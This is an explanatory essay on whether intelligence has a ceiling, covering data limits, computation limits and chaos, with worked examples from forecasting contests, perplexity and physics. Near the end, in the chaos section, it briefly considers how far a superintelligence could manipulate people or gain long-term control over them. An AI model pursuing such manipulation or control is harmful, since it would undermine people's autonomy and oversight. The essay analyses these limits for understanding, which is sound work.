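# Does intelligence have a ceiling? Limits set by data and by computation, and what they imply for superintelligence

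## The claim that intelligence has a ceiling, and how to state it so it can be tested

The claim that intelligence has a ceiling is that, on many tasks, the available information or the computation needed to process it limits how well any reasoner can do, and that capable people are already close to that limit. People argue about this mainly because of superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at most cognitive tasks. If people are already near the limit on a task, no system can do much better than they do. Researchers disagree about how many tasks are like this.

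People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, and most of these are rotations or mirror images of one another. An adult with a little practice never loses, so even the most intelligent machine imaginable could do no better than draw against them.

Nobody, however intelligent, can call a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time on average. Someone who calls heads with probability p is right with probability p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½, which equals ½ for every p.

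Chess differs from both. World champions lose to programs that run on a laptop, so the best human play must be well below the best possible play.

The *ceiling* of a task is the best score that any reasoner could reach on it with stated data, time and computing power. *Headroom* is the distance between the best human score and that ceiling. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, gives two reasons why headroom can be small. A task can be so easy that people do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Tic-tac-toe has zero headroom for the first reason, and the coin has zero headroom for the second.

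A great reputation among humans is a poor guide to where the ceiling lies. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen as an example. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, they call him "good at chess with respect to human performance levels" but deny that he is objectively good at it.

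Ceilings also differ in their cause. The coin has a *data limit* because the available data do not determine the answer. If a caller knows only that the coin is fair, more computing power would not help. Chess has a *computation limit*. The rules and the position determine the best move, but finding it for certain would in general require following more lines of play than any computer can.

The gap between human performance and perfection is the sum of the data limit, the computation limit and the headroom. Suppose, in an invented medical task, that the best doctors make the right diagnosis in 80 cases out of 100. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would get 92 right from the same scans, and the best possible program on the hospital's own computers would get 88. Of the 20 cases that the doctors miss, 8 come from the data limit and 4 from the computation limit. The remaining 8 are headroom,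 which is the most that a smarter program on those computers could gain over the doctors.

In practice, nobody knows the 88 and the 92 in advance. If a machine scores 85, we know the ceiling is at least 85. Showing that the ceiling is no higher than 88 requires an argument about the data or the computation, and such arguments are much harder to get than test scores.

### The claim in its present form

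The best-known recent version comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do. In posts from March 2026, reproduced in the economics writer Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet objected to treating intelligence as an unbounded quantity like height. He called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Raising it, he wrote, is less like building a taller tower and more like making a ball rounder, because more polishing hardly matters once the ball is nearly a sphere. He granted that individual people are not quite at the bound and that machines will have other advantages, such as faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages by using external tools.

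The "conversion ratio" has a definition behind it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is bad evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can buy as much skill as he likes. What counts is how efficiently a system turns information into skill. Leaving out a weight for how much each task matters, his formula comes to this:

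intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

*Priors* are the relevant information a system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant new information it gets in training. *Generalization difficulty* is how far good behaviour in new situations departs from the simplest behaviour that would have done well in training. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next number, −0.1, which is labelled "true".

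The denominator accounts for efficiency. Suppose a fast learner has absorbed enough after ten lessons, while a slow one needs ninety more of the same. Chollet counts only the first ten as experience for the fast learner and all hundred for the slow one, so the slow learner scores as less intelligent even if both end up equally skilled.

In the same paper, Chollet calls the ceiling on a task *optimal skill*, the highest skill that the best possible program could reach. He treats it as a property of the task. A particular learner's *potential*, the highest skill it could reach after ideal teaching, may be lower. A bound on the ratio would come from the limited amount of relevant information in a lesson. Chollet describes this as the amount by which an optimally intelligent learner could reduce its uncertainty, and no learner can get more from the lesson than that.

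The posts of March 2026 therefore claim both that the ratio has an upper bound and that people are already near it. The second claim does not follow from the definition, so supporting it requires measurements of people.

Smith had suggested a similar idea about a year before Chollet's posts, and he returned to it in a July 2026 essay. He accepts that AI is strong, and opens the essay with an AI model disproving an 87-year-old conjecture in mathematics. But he suggests that humans specialise in a few kinds of thinking, such as finding patterns in sparse data, turning them into judgement and putting them into words, and that we may be close to the theoretical maximum at those. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary man when discussing where to get lunch. Smith expects AI to overtake Tao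 at mathematics, but thinks it may never choose lunch much better than a thoughtful person does.

Smith gives two reasons why intelligence might top out like this. First, data contain a limited amount of information, so even an infinitely advanced model will run out of information to extract. Second, where data are endless, the computation needed to extract more from them may grow extremely fast. He also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Smith presents the ceiling as a possibility and says we do not yet know whether it exists.

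*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposing view that limits and bottlenecks exist but give no reason to expect AI to stop close to the human range.

Policy proposals already depend on whether intelligence has a ceiling near human level. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such limits are useful only if AI can become much smarter than people, at least on the tasks that affect whether people stay in control.

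### Quality, speed and copies

A superintelligence could exceed people through better thinking, greater speed, or many copies working together. Other writers define the term differently. Heninger and Johnson use it for something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still obeys the laws of physics, which suits their purpose because anything it cannot do, nothing weaker can do either. Hector Zenil of King's College London, in an interview in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), describes a system that abstracts the key features of data flawlessly and then makes predictions "where predictions are possible". Such a system is at the ceiling by definition, but a superintelligence must also be superhuman, so none could exist for a task where people are already at the ceiling.

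The broader definition is more useful for testing the claim because its parts can vary independently. Chollet's ratio measures the quality of thought, meaning how much a reasoner gets out of given information. His 2019 paper lists efficiency in computation, time and energy as separate things that one might also want to measure. A bound on the ratio therefore does not limit speed. A mind that thought exactly as well as a good engineer, but 50 times as fast, would get through a year of the engineer's thinking in about a week.

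Running more copies of a mind is also different from making each one more intelligent. Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a reply to an earlier essay by Chollet, describes a thought experiment in which simulating a larger, faster population of average humans speeds up scientific discovery. Smith makes a similar economic argument that the fertility rate determines the number of human minds, whereas anyone with the money can build another data center and run more AI agents in it.

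Adding researchers can raise the chance of solving a problem even if none of them is smarter than the first. If one researcher has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem in a year, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. This calculation assumes that they succeed or fail independently, and exact copies of one mind may well all make the same mistake. For some tasks, adding people doesn't help at all. If a hundred people guess the result of a fair coin toss, their majority vote is right half the time, just as each of them is.

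### What to fix before asking

The question "Are people near the ceiling?" can't be answered without specifying the task, the score, the data, the time and computing power, and the people, because changing any one of these can reverse the answer.

Forecasting is too vague a task to have a ceiling, but stating on 1 June the probability that the incumbent wins in November has one. The ceiling is different if the same question is asked on the eve of the vote.

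The score is harder to get right than it looks, as a recent proposal from OpenAI shows. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests that AI developers adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that developers have held back from training, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the company's latest models are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with about 2.2 for the latest models.

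The lowest possible value, or floor, is above zero because no one can predict human text with certainty. In caveats that Mint's *Explained* reprints, Pachocki says that OpenAI does not know where the floor is. The room left for improvement depends on it. OpenAI has gone from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.8, an improvement of 0.11. If the floor is 0.7, that is about half of the possible improvement over GPT-4 (0.11 of 0.21). If the floor is 0.3, it is less than a fifth (0.11 of 0.61).

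A flattening perplexity score also doesn't have to mean flattening ability. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will go with larger leaps in intelligence. Perplexity also doesn't reflect anything that happens after a model's initial training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better by this measure than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, because OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from later training and the shift to models that reason step by step. Someone who watched only perplexity would have concluded around the end of 2025 that the models were near a ceiling.

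OpenAI Five, a system trained by OpenAI to play the video game Dota 2, beat human players. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) reports that it needed 45,000 years of game time to do so, while professionals have spent fewer than ten years on the game. The system therefore had more than 4,500 times as much practice. A large computer cluster can get through that much play quickly, so the system seems to learn quickly when measured in calendar time. But its *sample efficiency* was poor, meaning that it needed a lot of data to reach a given level of skill. Humans could beat it after a few days of practice. Whether the system counts as better than humans at Dota depends on whether the comparison gives both sides the same number of games or the same number of months.

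Time limits can reverse a result in the same way. In 2024 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, gave human experts and AI agents the same unfamiliar machine-learning problems. Lovely reports in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* that the agents beat the experts when both had two hours, but the median expert won when both had longer. Even at eight hours, the best agents beat well over a third of the experts. Those agents are long out of date, so the result is no guide to current ones, but it does show that whether the same systems were "better than experts" on the same problems depended on the time allowed.

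The last thing to specify is the *human baseline*, the people the machine is compared with, who may be one expert, a team, or a team with software. Suppose the task is to estimate a product's sales next quarter. Part of the error comes from events that no one can foresee from today's data. Even the best possible predictor would have this *irreducible error*. Suppose its typical size is 6 units, and an expert's own misjudgements add an independent error with a typical size of 8. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so her total error is √(6² + 8²) = 10. The best possible predictor would have an error of 6, which is 40 percent lower, so there appears to be plenty of room to improve on a single expert.

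If sixteen such experts replace her and a program averages their estimates, the error from independent misjudgements is divided by √16, falling from 8 to 2. The team's total error is then √(6² + 2²), or about 6.3, and the perfect reasoner improves on that by only 5 percent. The room for improvement has gone from ample to almost none, although the task, the data and the ceiling are the same.

Real teams do worse than this, because experts read the same reports and make the same mistakes. If half the variance in their misjudgements is common to all sixteen, the team's error is about 8.4 and the perfect reasoner cuts it by 28 percent. How much a team's judgement can be improved therefore depends partly on how alike its members think.

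The right baseline depends on the question. A firm deciding whether to replace an analyst needs a comparison with one expert. If the question is whether AI could outmanoeuvre a government, the team with software is the fairer comparison. Chollet implicitly chooses this stronger baseline when he remarks that external tools give people most of the machines' advantages. Towell replies in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that a notebook stores facts but does not help anyone hold many of them in mind at once. The baseline also needs to specify the software, because a chess team with a modern engine plays about as well as the engine, which makes the comparison one between two machines.

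For a single task, the testable claim is that the best possible score with the given data, time and computing power exceeds the baseline by less than a stated margin. The general claim is about how many of the tasks that matter meet this condition.

### The questions in order

It saves work to ask about a task in the following order, since an early answer can make some of the later questions unnecessary.

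1. **Do the data contain the answer?** For the coin they do not, and no amount of thought or computing power will help.

2. **Do errors grow?** Data can contain the answer in principle and still be useless in practice, if small mistakes in measurement multiply. An error of one part in a thousand that doubles every day is as large as the thing itself after ten days, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

3. **Is the computation feasible?** This is the question for chess, where the answer is there on the board and the trouble is the number of steps. A task can be infeasible to solve exactly and still leave room for very good approximate answers.

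4. **How far are people from the ceiling?** Only here does the human baseline come in. The first three questions are about the task and would have the same answers if humans had never existed.

5. **Can the ceiling be moved?** A ceiling holds for stated data, and sometimes one can go and get more. High-speed film of the coin leaving the thumb would make the toss a different problem. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) has the example of the race to fly in 1903. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers' and failed, while the Wrights, on the columnist's account, succeeded through constant correction.

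6. **What does the task contribute to overall power?** Large headroom on a task that decides little may matter less than small headroom on one that decides a lot. The same column cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, took 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget of almost $2 billion, or roughly $80 million. The plants that produced the uranium and plutonium took 80 percent. Budget shares are a crude measure of this, because a cheap step can still be an indispensable one, and Robert Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without the scientists either.

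## Checking whether the data contain the answer

The coin toss is an extreme case of a data limit. More often, the data make one answer more likely without making it certain. Suppose that, given everything anyone can know on Monday, the chance of rain on Friday is 70 percent. The best possible forecast is then 70 percent, and about three in ten such Fridays will still be dry.

The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts like this is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. Lower scores are better. If the chance of rain is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and one who says 0.6 can expect 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22. A perfect forecaster therefore scores only 0.01 better, on average, than one who is off by ten percentage points.

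In general, if the true probability is p and the forecaster says q,

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error. It doesn't contain q, so the forecaster can't change it. The second term is the forecaster's own mistake, and because it is squared, small mistakes add very little to the score. Someone who knows nothing and always says 0.5 scores 0.25, only 0.04 worse than the best possible expected score. The gain is also hard to detect. The better forecaster would need about 340 forecasts of this kind before her expected lead reached two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in an average).

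Whether 0.01 is a small gain depends on what the forecast is for. If a betting market priced rain at 0.6, someone who knew the true chance could pay 60 cents for a contract worth 70 cents on average, a return of 17 percent. If the task is just to say "rain" or "no rain", both forecasters say "rain" and are wrong 30 percent of the time, so the advantage disappears. Machine-learning researchers call the lowest possible error rate on such a task the *Bayes error*. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, write it as the probability of the less likely answer, averaged over all cases.

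### Processing adds no information

Information theory has a general result about this, the *data-processing inequality*. Let X be what someone wants to know, Y the data, and Z anything computed from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The result means that Z gives no more information about X than Y does. It holds for any computation of any length, including one run by a superintelligence.

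Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate and make the number easier to read, but it can't recover a digit that the blur has wiped out. If a crisp digit appears there, the software has filled it in from other information, such as what plates usually look like.

The inequality limits what can be learned from Y alone, but reasoners seldom start with nothing. A radiologist sees more in a scan than a layman does partly because she has studied thousands of other scans, and those are data too. If W stands for what a reasoner already knows, the limit is the information in Y and W together. The inequality shows that a ceiling exists, but not how much of the available information people use today.

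In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, analysed a case where the ceiling is as low as possible. With a *one-time pad*, sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. The sender shifts each letter forward in the alphabet by the amount given by the matching key letter (A means 0, B means 1, and so on), returning to A after Z.

Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the letters KWB. The message was YES if the key was MSJ, but NAY if the key was XWD. Each of the 26³ = 17,576 possible three-letter messages fits exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely, so the ciphertext carries no information about the message beyond its length. With unlimited computing power, the eavesdropper could try every key, but she would only get a list of all 17,576 messages and no reason to prefer one, apart from what she already believed about the sender.

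This no longer holds if the sender uses a key twice. Subtracting one ciphertext from the other then cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages, which is often enough to work out both. American codebreakers read some Soviet wartime cables because the Soviet Union had issued duplicate pages of its pads. Most modern ciphers use a short key, so a long ciphertext usually determines the message, and only a limit on computation protects it.

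### When there are too few data

Data can also be relevant to the question but too few to answer it. Suppose someone wants to know whether a coin is fair or has a 0.51 chance of heads. After n tosses, the standard error of the share of heads is about 0.5/√n, so it takes about 10,000 tosses for the 0.01 gap to equal two standard errors.

This is true whoever does the analysis. The order of heads and tails carries no information about which coin it is, so no method is better than counting the heads. After 10,000 tosses the fair coin gives about 5,000 heads and the other about 5,100, each give or take 50. If both coins were equally likely to begin with, the best rule is to choose the fair coin below 5,050 heads and the other coin above, which is wrong about 16 percent of the time. Even the best possible analyst would be wrong about 46 percent of the time after 100 tosses, and about 2 percent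 of the time after 40,000.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a superintelligence could learn far more from very little data than people imagine. In the story, humans with an average IQ of 140 receive about four million bits through the flickering of the stars, then have ten years to study them before the next batch. After a few batches, their physicists have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

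In the argument's best-known claim, Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence hooked up to a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the time it had seen "the third frame of a falling apple". He adds that one frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass. He allows that the machine might still favour Newton's theory at that point, with general relativity only "under direct consideration". He is therefore claiming that the machine would consider the theory, which is much weaker than claiming it would establish it.

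He accepts that data set limits. On average, one more bit can rule out no more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it. But he thinks these limits lie far above anything people have achieved. Twenty bits are enough in principle to pick one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and a single webcam image contains millions of bits. His standard of comparison is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates on the data. It would need infinite computing power, so his argument is only about what the data allow, not how much computation is needed.

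A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He reads the passage as saying that the machine would rate Newtonian gravity as highly probable after three frames, and general relativity as fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. He grants that "invent" could mean only writing down the equations, but thinks this would be no achievement, since random typing could also produce them.

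On his stronger reading, the frames are clearly not enough. They could reveal that solid objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple falls with constant acceleration, but after that each new frame adds less. A video of two falling apples would even count against Newtonian gravity, because the apples don't visibly move toward each other. Two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a light breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To explain the fall by gravity, the machine would have to suppose that an unseen object below the picture is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in it. It could suppose instead that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

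Bayes' rule helps show what the two writers disagree about. The odds between two theories after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much more probable one theory makes the data than the other does. When an apple falls one metre, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by at most about a billionth of a metre, while a webcam pixel covers about a millimetre. The multiplier is therefore practically 1, and the odds stay where the machine's prior assumptions put them.

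Yudkowsky is right that prior assumptions can help a lot. The equations of general relativity are short, and Bernhard Riemann had already developed the geometry they use, so a mind that searched through simple theories could have this one on its list. Even the spaceship supports him a little, because Einstein's route to the theory began with the observation that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. But titotal is right that the frames give no reason to move the theory up the list. Astronomers supplied that reason with centuries of observations of Mercury's orbit, and with photographs taken during an eclipse to check whether the Sun bends starlight by about one two-thousandth of a degree.

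The theory's initial rank on the list depends on how heavily one penalises a hypothesis for extra assumptions, such as a camera and a planet out of shot. Neither writer calculates this rank. titotal does show that a strong prior can mislead. Both pictures in his essay are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a machine that inferred general relativity from them would be wrong about the world they depict.

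I think we can infer little from the apple example about what real systems could do because, as titotal himself points out, they would have far more than three frames.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 tested what people could predict from very rich data. It used a study of thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers had collected data on each family at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest and its results.

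The organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years up to the child's age 9. For half of the families, they also provided six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had faced eviction or material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. Contestants had to predict these outcomes for the other half, and the organisers scored the final predictions on families whose outcomes no contestant had seen.

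Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every family the average. The best R² was about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives more exact figures of 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. An R² of 0.19 leaves 81 percent of the squared error from predicting the average, so the typical error is only 10 percent smaller (√0.81 = 0.9).

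A simple benchmark did almost as well as the winners. It used four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age 9. Many of the 160 teams did worse than the benchmark.

We would expect a low R² if the ceiling were low. If every Friday has a 0.7 chance of rain, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 every time and gets an R² of zero, because no one can beat the average. But we would also see an R² near zero if the data contained the answer and all the teams had missed it, so the score alone isn't enough to show which is true.

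Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated why the predictions of grades had failed. They interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far from the winning model's predictions. They divided squared error as the Brier formula above does. *Irreducible error* is the variation in outcomes among people whose recorded inputs are identical. *Learning error* is the model's error in estimating the average outcome for such people.

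The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error, including events after age 9. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed and her grades collapsed. Charles had a grade average of 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15, because he spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. The survey also missed some causes that were already present by age 9. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Other things the survey measured too coarsely. When asked about her mother, Hennessey ticked "not very close", the lowest option on the form, although the two physically fought. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

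Learning error was probably large as well. Even with only 1,000 of the 12,942 variables and only pairwise interactions, a linear model would have 500,500 parameters to estimate from 2,121 children. Data on more children would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Measuring more variables would reduce the irreducible error but could make learning harder.

Lundberg and colleagues could not say how much of the total error came from each source. One could measure the irreducible part directly by finding many children with identical inputs and seeing how much their grades varied, but with 12,942 variables, no two children are likely to match.

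Later work on the same families gives little sign that the contestants missed something easy. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes at age 15. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as household income (R² of 0.53) and the child's height (0.62). But a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 predicted height about as well as the elaborate one. The study used standard methods, so newer ones, such as models pretrained on many other tables of data, could do better.

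A Dutch contest tested both richer records and newer models. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models used a survey with 1,382 usable respondents, and others used government registers covering about six million people.

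The measure was F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted, and is 1 for perfect predictions. The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59. Both used decision trees, a well-established method. A fine-tuned large language model and a transformer trained on sequences of life events each scored 0.57 on the register data. A simple model using only people's stated plans for having children scored 0.64 on the survey data.

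Sivak and colleagues also estimated the ceiling separately, which the earlier contest had not done. They simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions determine who tries for a child, and chance determines when conception happens, whether the pregnancy survives and whether contraception fails. The best possible F1 in this simulation was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. This range is well above 0.76, so chance in reproduction doesn't explain all of the remaining error.

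But we can't count the whole gap as headroom. The simulation leaves out chance events in the rest of life, such as a break-up or a lost job, and assumes that nobody's plans change, so its estimate is too high. It also treats as luck some differences in fertility that genetic or health data might partly predict, which makes the estimate too low for anyone who has such data.

### Why today's best error need not be the floor

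The usual mistake is to treat the error of today's best predictor as irreducible. In the rain example, we knew the irreducible error was 0.21 because we chose the probability ourselves. In the Fragile Families Challenge, we know only that it is no higher than the winner's error.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that error is irreducible only relative to a stated set of information, and that current accuracy can't show how close we are to the ceiling. The paper is right about this but goes too far in concluding that the limits are unknowable. If we understand how the data arise, we can sometimes calculate the limit exactly, as with the one-time pad, or estimate part of it, as with births.

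Even a direct attempt to measure the floor, the lowest error any model could achieve, can go wrong. One method is to show each picture to about 50 people and treat their disagreement as a measure of how uncertain the right answer is. Ushio and colleagues describe an estimate made this way that was higher than the error of an existing image model. No model can have an error below the true floor, so the estimate must have been wrong. The people had labelled shrunken versions of the photographs, while the official labels effectively dated from before the shrinking. The model also saw only the shrunken versions, yet its error was just 0.05 percent in a two-class version of the task, so the pixels evidently contained information that the people couldn't use.

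The most direct way to test whether an error is irreducible is to try to build a better model. If the new model makes fewer errors on new cases with the same inputs, the old error was partly learning error. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that the error is irreducible, and the evidence is stronger when the models tried are very different from one another. The 160 Fragile Families entries were closer to each other than the best of them was to the truth, but they also learned from the same small sample.

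Repeated measurement tests whether the error comes from noise in the records. Suppose one-fifth of the variation in recorded grades is due to careless reporting. Even a perfect predictor of children's real grades would then have an R² of only 0.8. Averaging four independent reports would cut the noise from one-fifth to one-twentieth of the original variation, raising the same predictor's R² to 0.8 ÷ 0.85, or 0.94. Consistent with this, Cantrell and colleagues found that outcomes combining several survey questions had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the others, although the two groups also cover different subjects.

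Better data can test whether apparent chance is really missing information. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* did this with essays by people born in Britain in 1958, a kind of data that social surveys rarely use. The result comes from a single cohort and may not apply to today's pupils. The Dutch contest offers a clearer comparison. Sivak and colleagues compared the best survey model with the best register model on the same people, and the survey model made smaller errors, largely because the survey had asked people whether they planned to have a child. The register models had scored similarly despite using very different methods, which made their error look like the lowest possible.

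## Checking how fast small errors grow

Small errors in the data can grow quickly even under a simple rule. One such rule takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, the sequence goes 0.84, 0.54, 0.99. Starting from 0.3001, the sequence looks the same at first, but by the twelfth step one sequence is at 0.55 and the other at 0.15. The rule involves no randomness, but someone who knew the starting number to only three decimal places could not predict the sequence's value after twelve steps.

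Systems like this are *chaotic*. While an error is still small, it grows exponentially on average:

error at time t = initial error × e^(λt)

The constant λ (lambda) is the *Lyapunov exponent*, and the error doubles every 0.69/λ units of time. The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead anyone can forecast the system before small measurement errors swamp the forecast. Solving the formula for t gives

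horizon = (1/λ) × ln(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Suppose errors double every two days. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely then extends a forecast by about 20 days, because the error must double about ten more times to reach the same size. A further 20 days would require another factor of 1,000. Extending the forecast by a year would allow about 182 more doublings, so it would require instruments more than 10⁵⁴ times better.

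### When smaller errors grow faster

In this formula, the horizon grows slowly but has no upper limit. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1969) went further, proposing that some deterministic fluids are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". In these fluids, errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to larger scales. Better instruments confine the initial error to smaller eddies, where it grows faster, so each improvement extends the horizon by less than the last.

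According to slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2017), whether the forecast horizon is finite depends on how the energy of the flow is divided between scales. If k is the number of waves that fit into a given distance, the energy at that scale is roughly proportional to k^(−p). An error then takes a time proportional to k^((p−3)/2) to spread to eddies twice as large.

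For p = 5/3, each halving of scale multiplies this time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. Suppose the last step, up to the largest weather systems, takes 5 days. An error that starts at an infinitely small scale then needs

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

The ten largest steps, which span a factor of about 1,000 in size, account for 13.4 of those days. All the finer scales together add about three hours. If p is 3 or more, the steps don't get shorter and the sum has no limit.

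In the real atmosphere, p is about 3 for weather systems larger than roughly 400 km and about 5/3 for smaller ones. There are only a few doublings between 400 km and the size of the planet, so the total could still be finite. But Lorenz's model used 5/3 for the large systems too, and *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes this mismatch as the main objection to his model. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable. Nobody has proved that the full equations of three-dimensional fluid motion have a finite prediction horizon.

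### Chaos as a ceiling on any intelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos puts a provable ceiling on what any intelligence can do. Every instrument has finite precision, and at small enough scales heat and quantum effects add uncertainty that nobody can remove. Chaos amplifies this uncertainty until it affects things people care about, and no amount of thought can recover the lost information.

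Their simplest example, from Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), is a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others. A ball that is slightly off course hits a slightly different part of the curved edge and leaves at a different angle. By the next disk, its error has grown by a factor of at least 5, which is twice the distance between the disks divided by their radius. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one.

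Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out placing the ball more precisely than this. But for a pinball weighing about 80 grams, the principle allows a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The vibration of the atoms in the disks would probably matter long before that. Even the extra factor of ten million in precision would add only about ten bounces, so the argument still holds.

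A ceiling of 12 bounces still leaves a lot of room for better predictions. Someone who can judge the ball's position by eye to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces, and a camera accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre would allow about five.

The proof covers idealised systems whose rules we know. Heninger and Johnson are much more tentative about people. They cite evidence that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but add that the same neurons can also behave non-chaotically. They leave open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, and whether it amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty up to the level of behaviour. The amplification could stop at some level in between, as it does in a computer, where circuits reset slightly wrong voltages to 0 or 1 before the errors build up.

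They think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, especially to gain precise, long-term control over them. Their claim about chaos in human behaviour is a conjecture about brains, and the pinball calculation does not support it. Manipulation also doesn't always require long-term prediction. A salesman can sell a customer a car today without knowing what she will be thinking next month.

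### How far ahead weather forecasts reach

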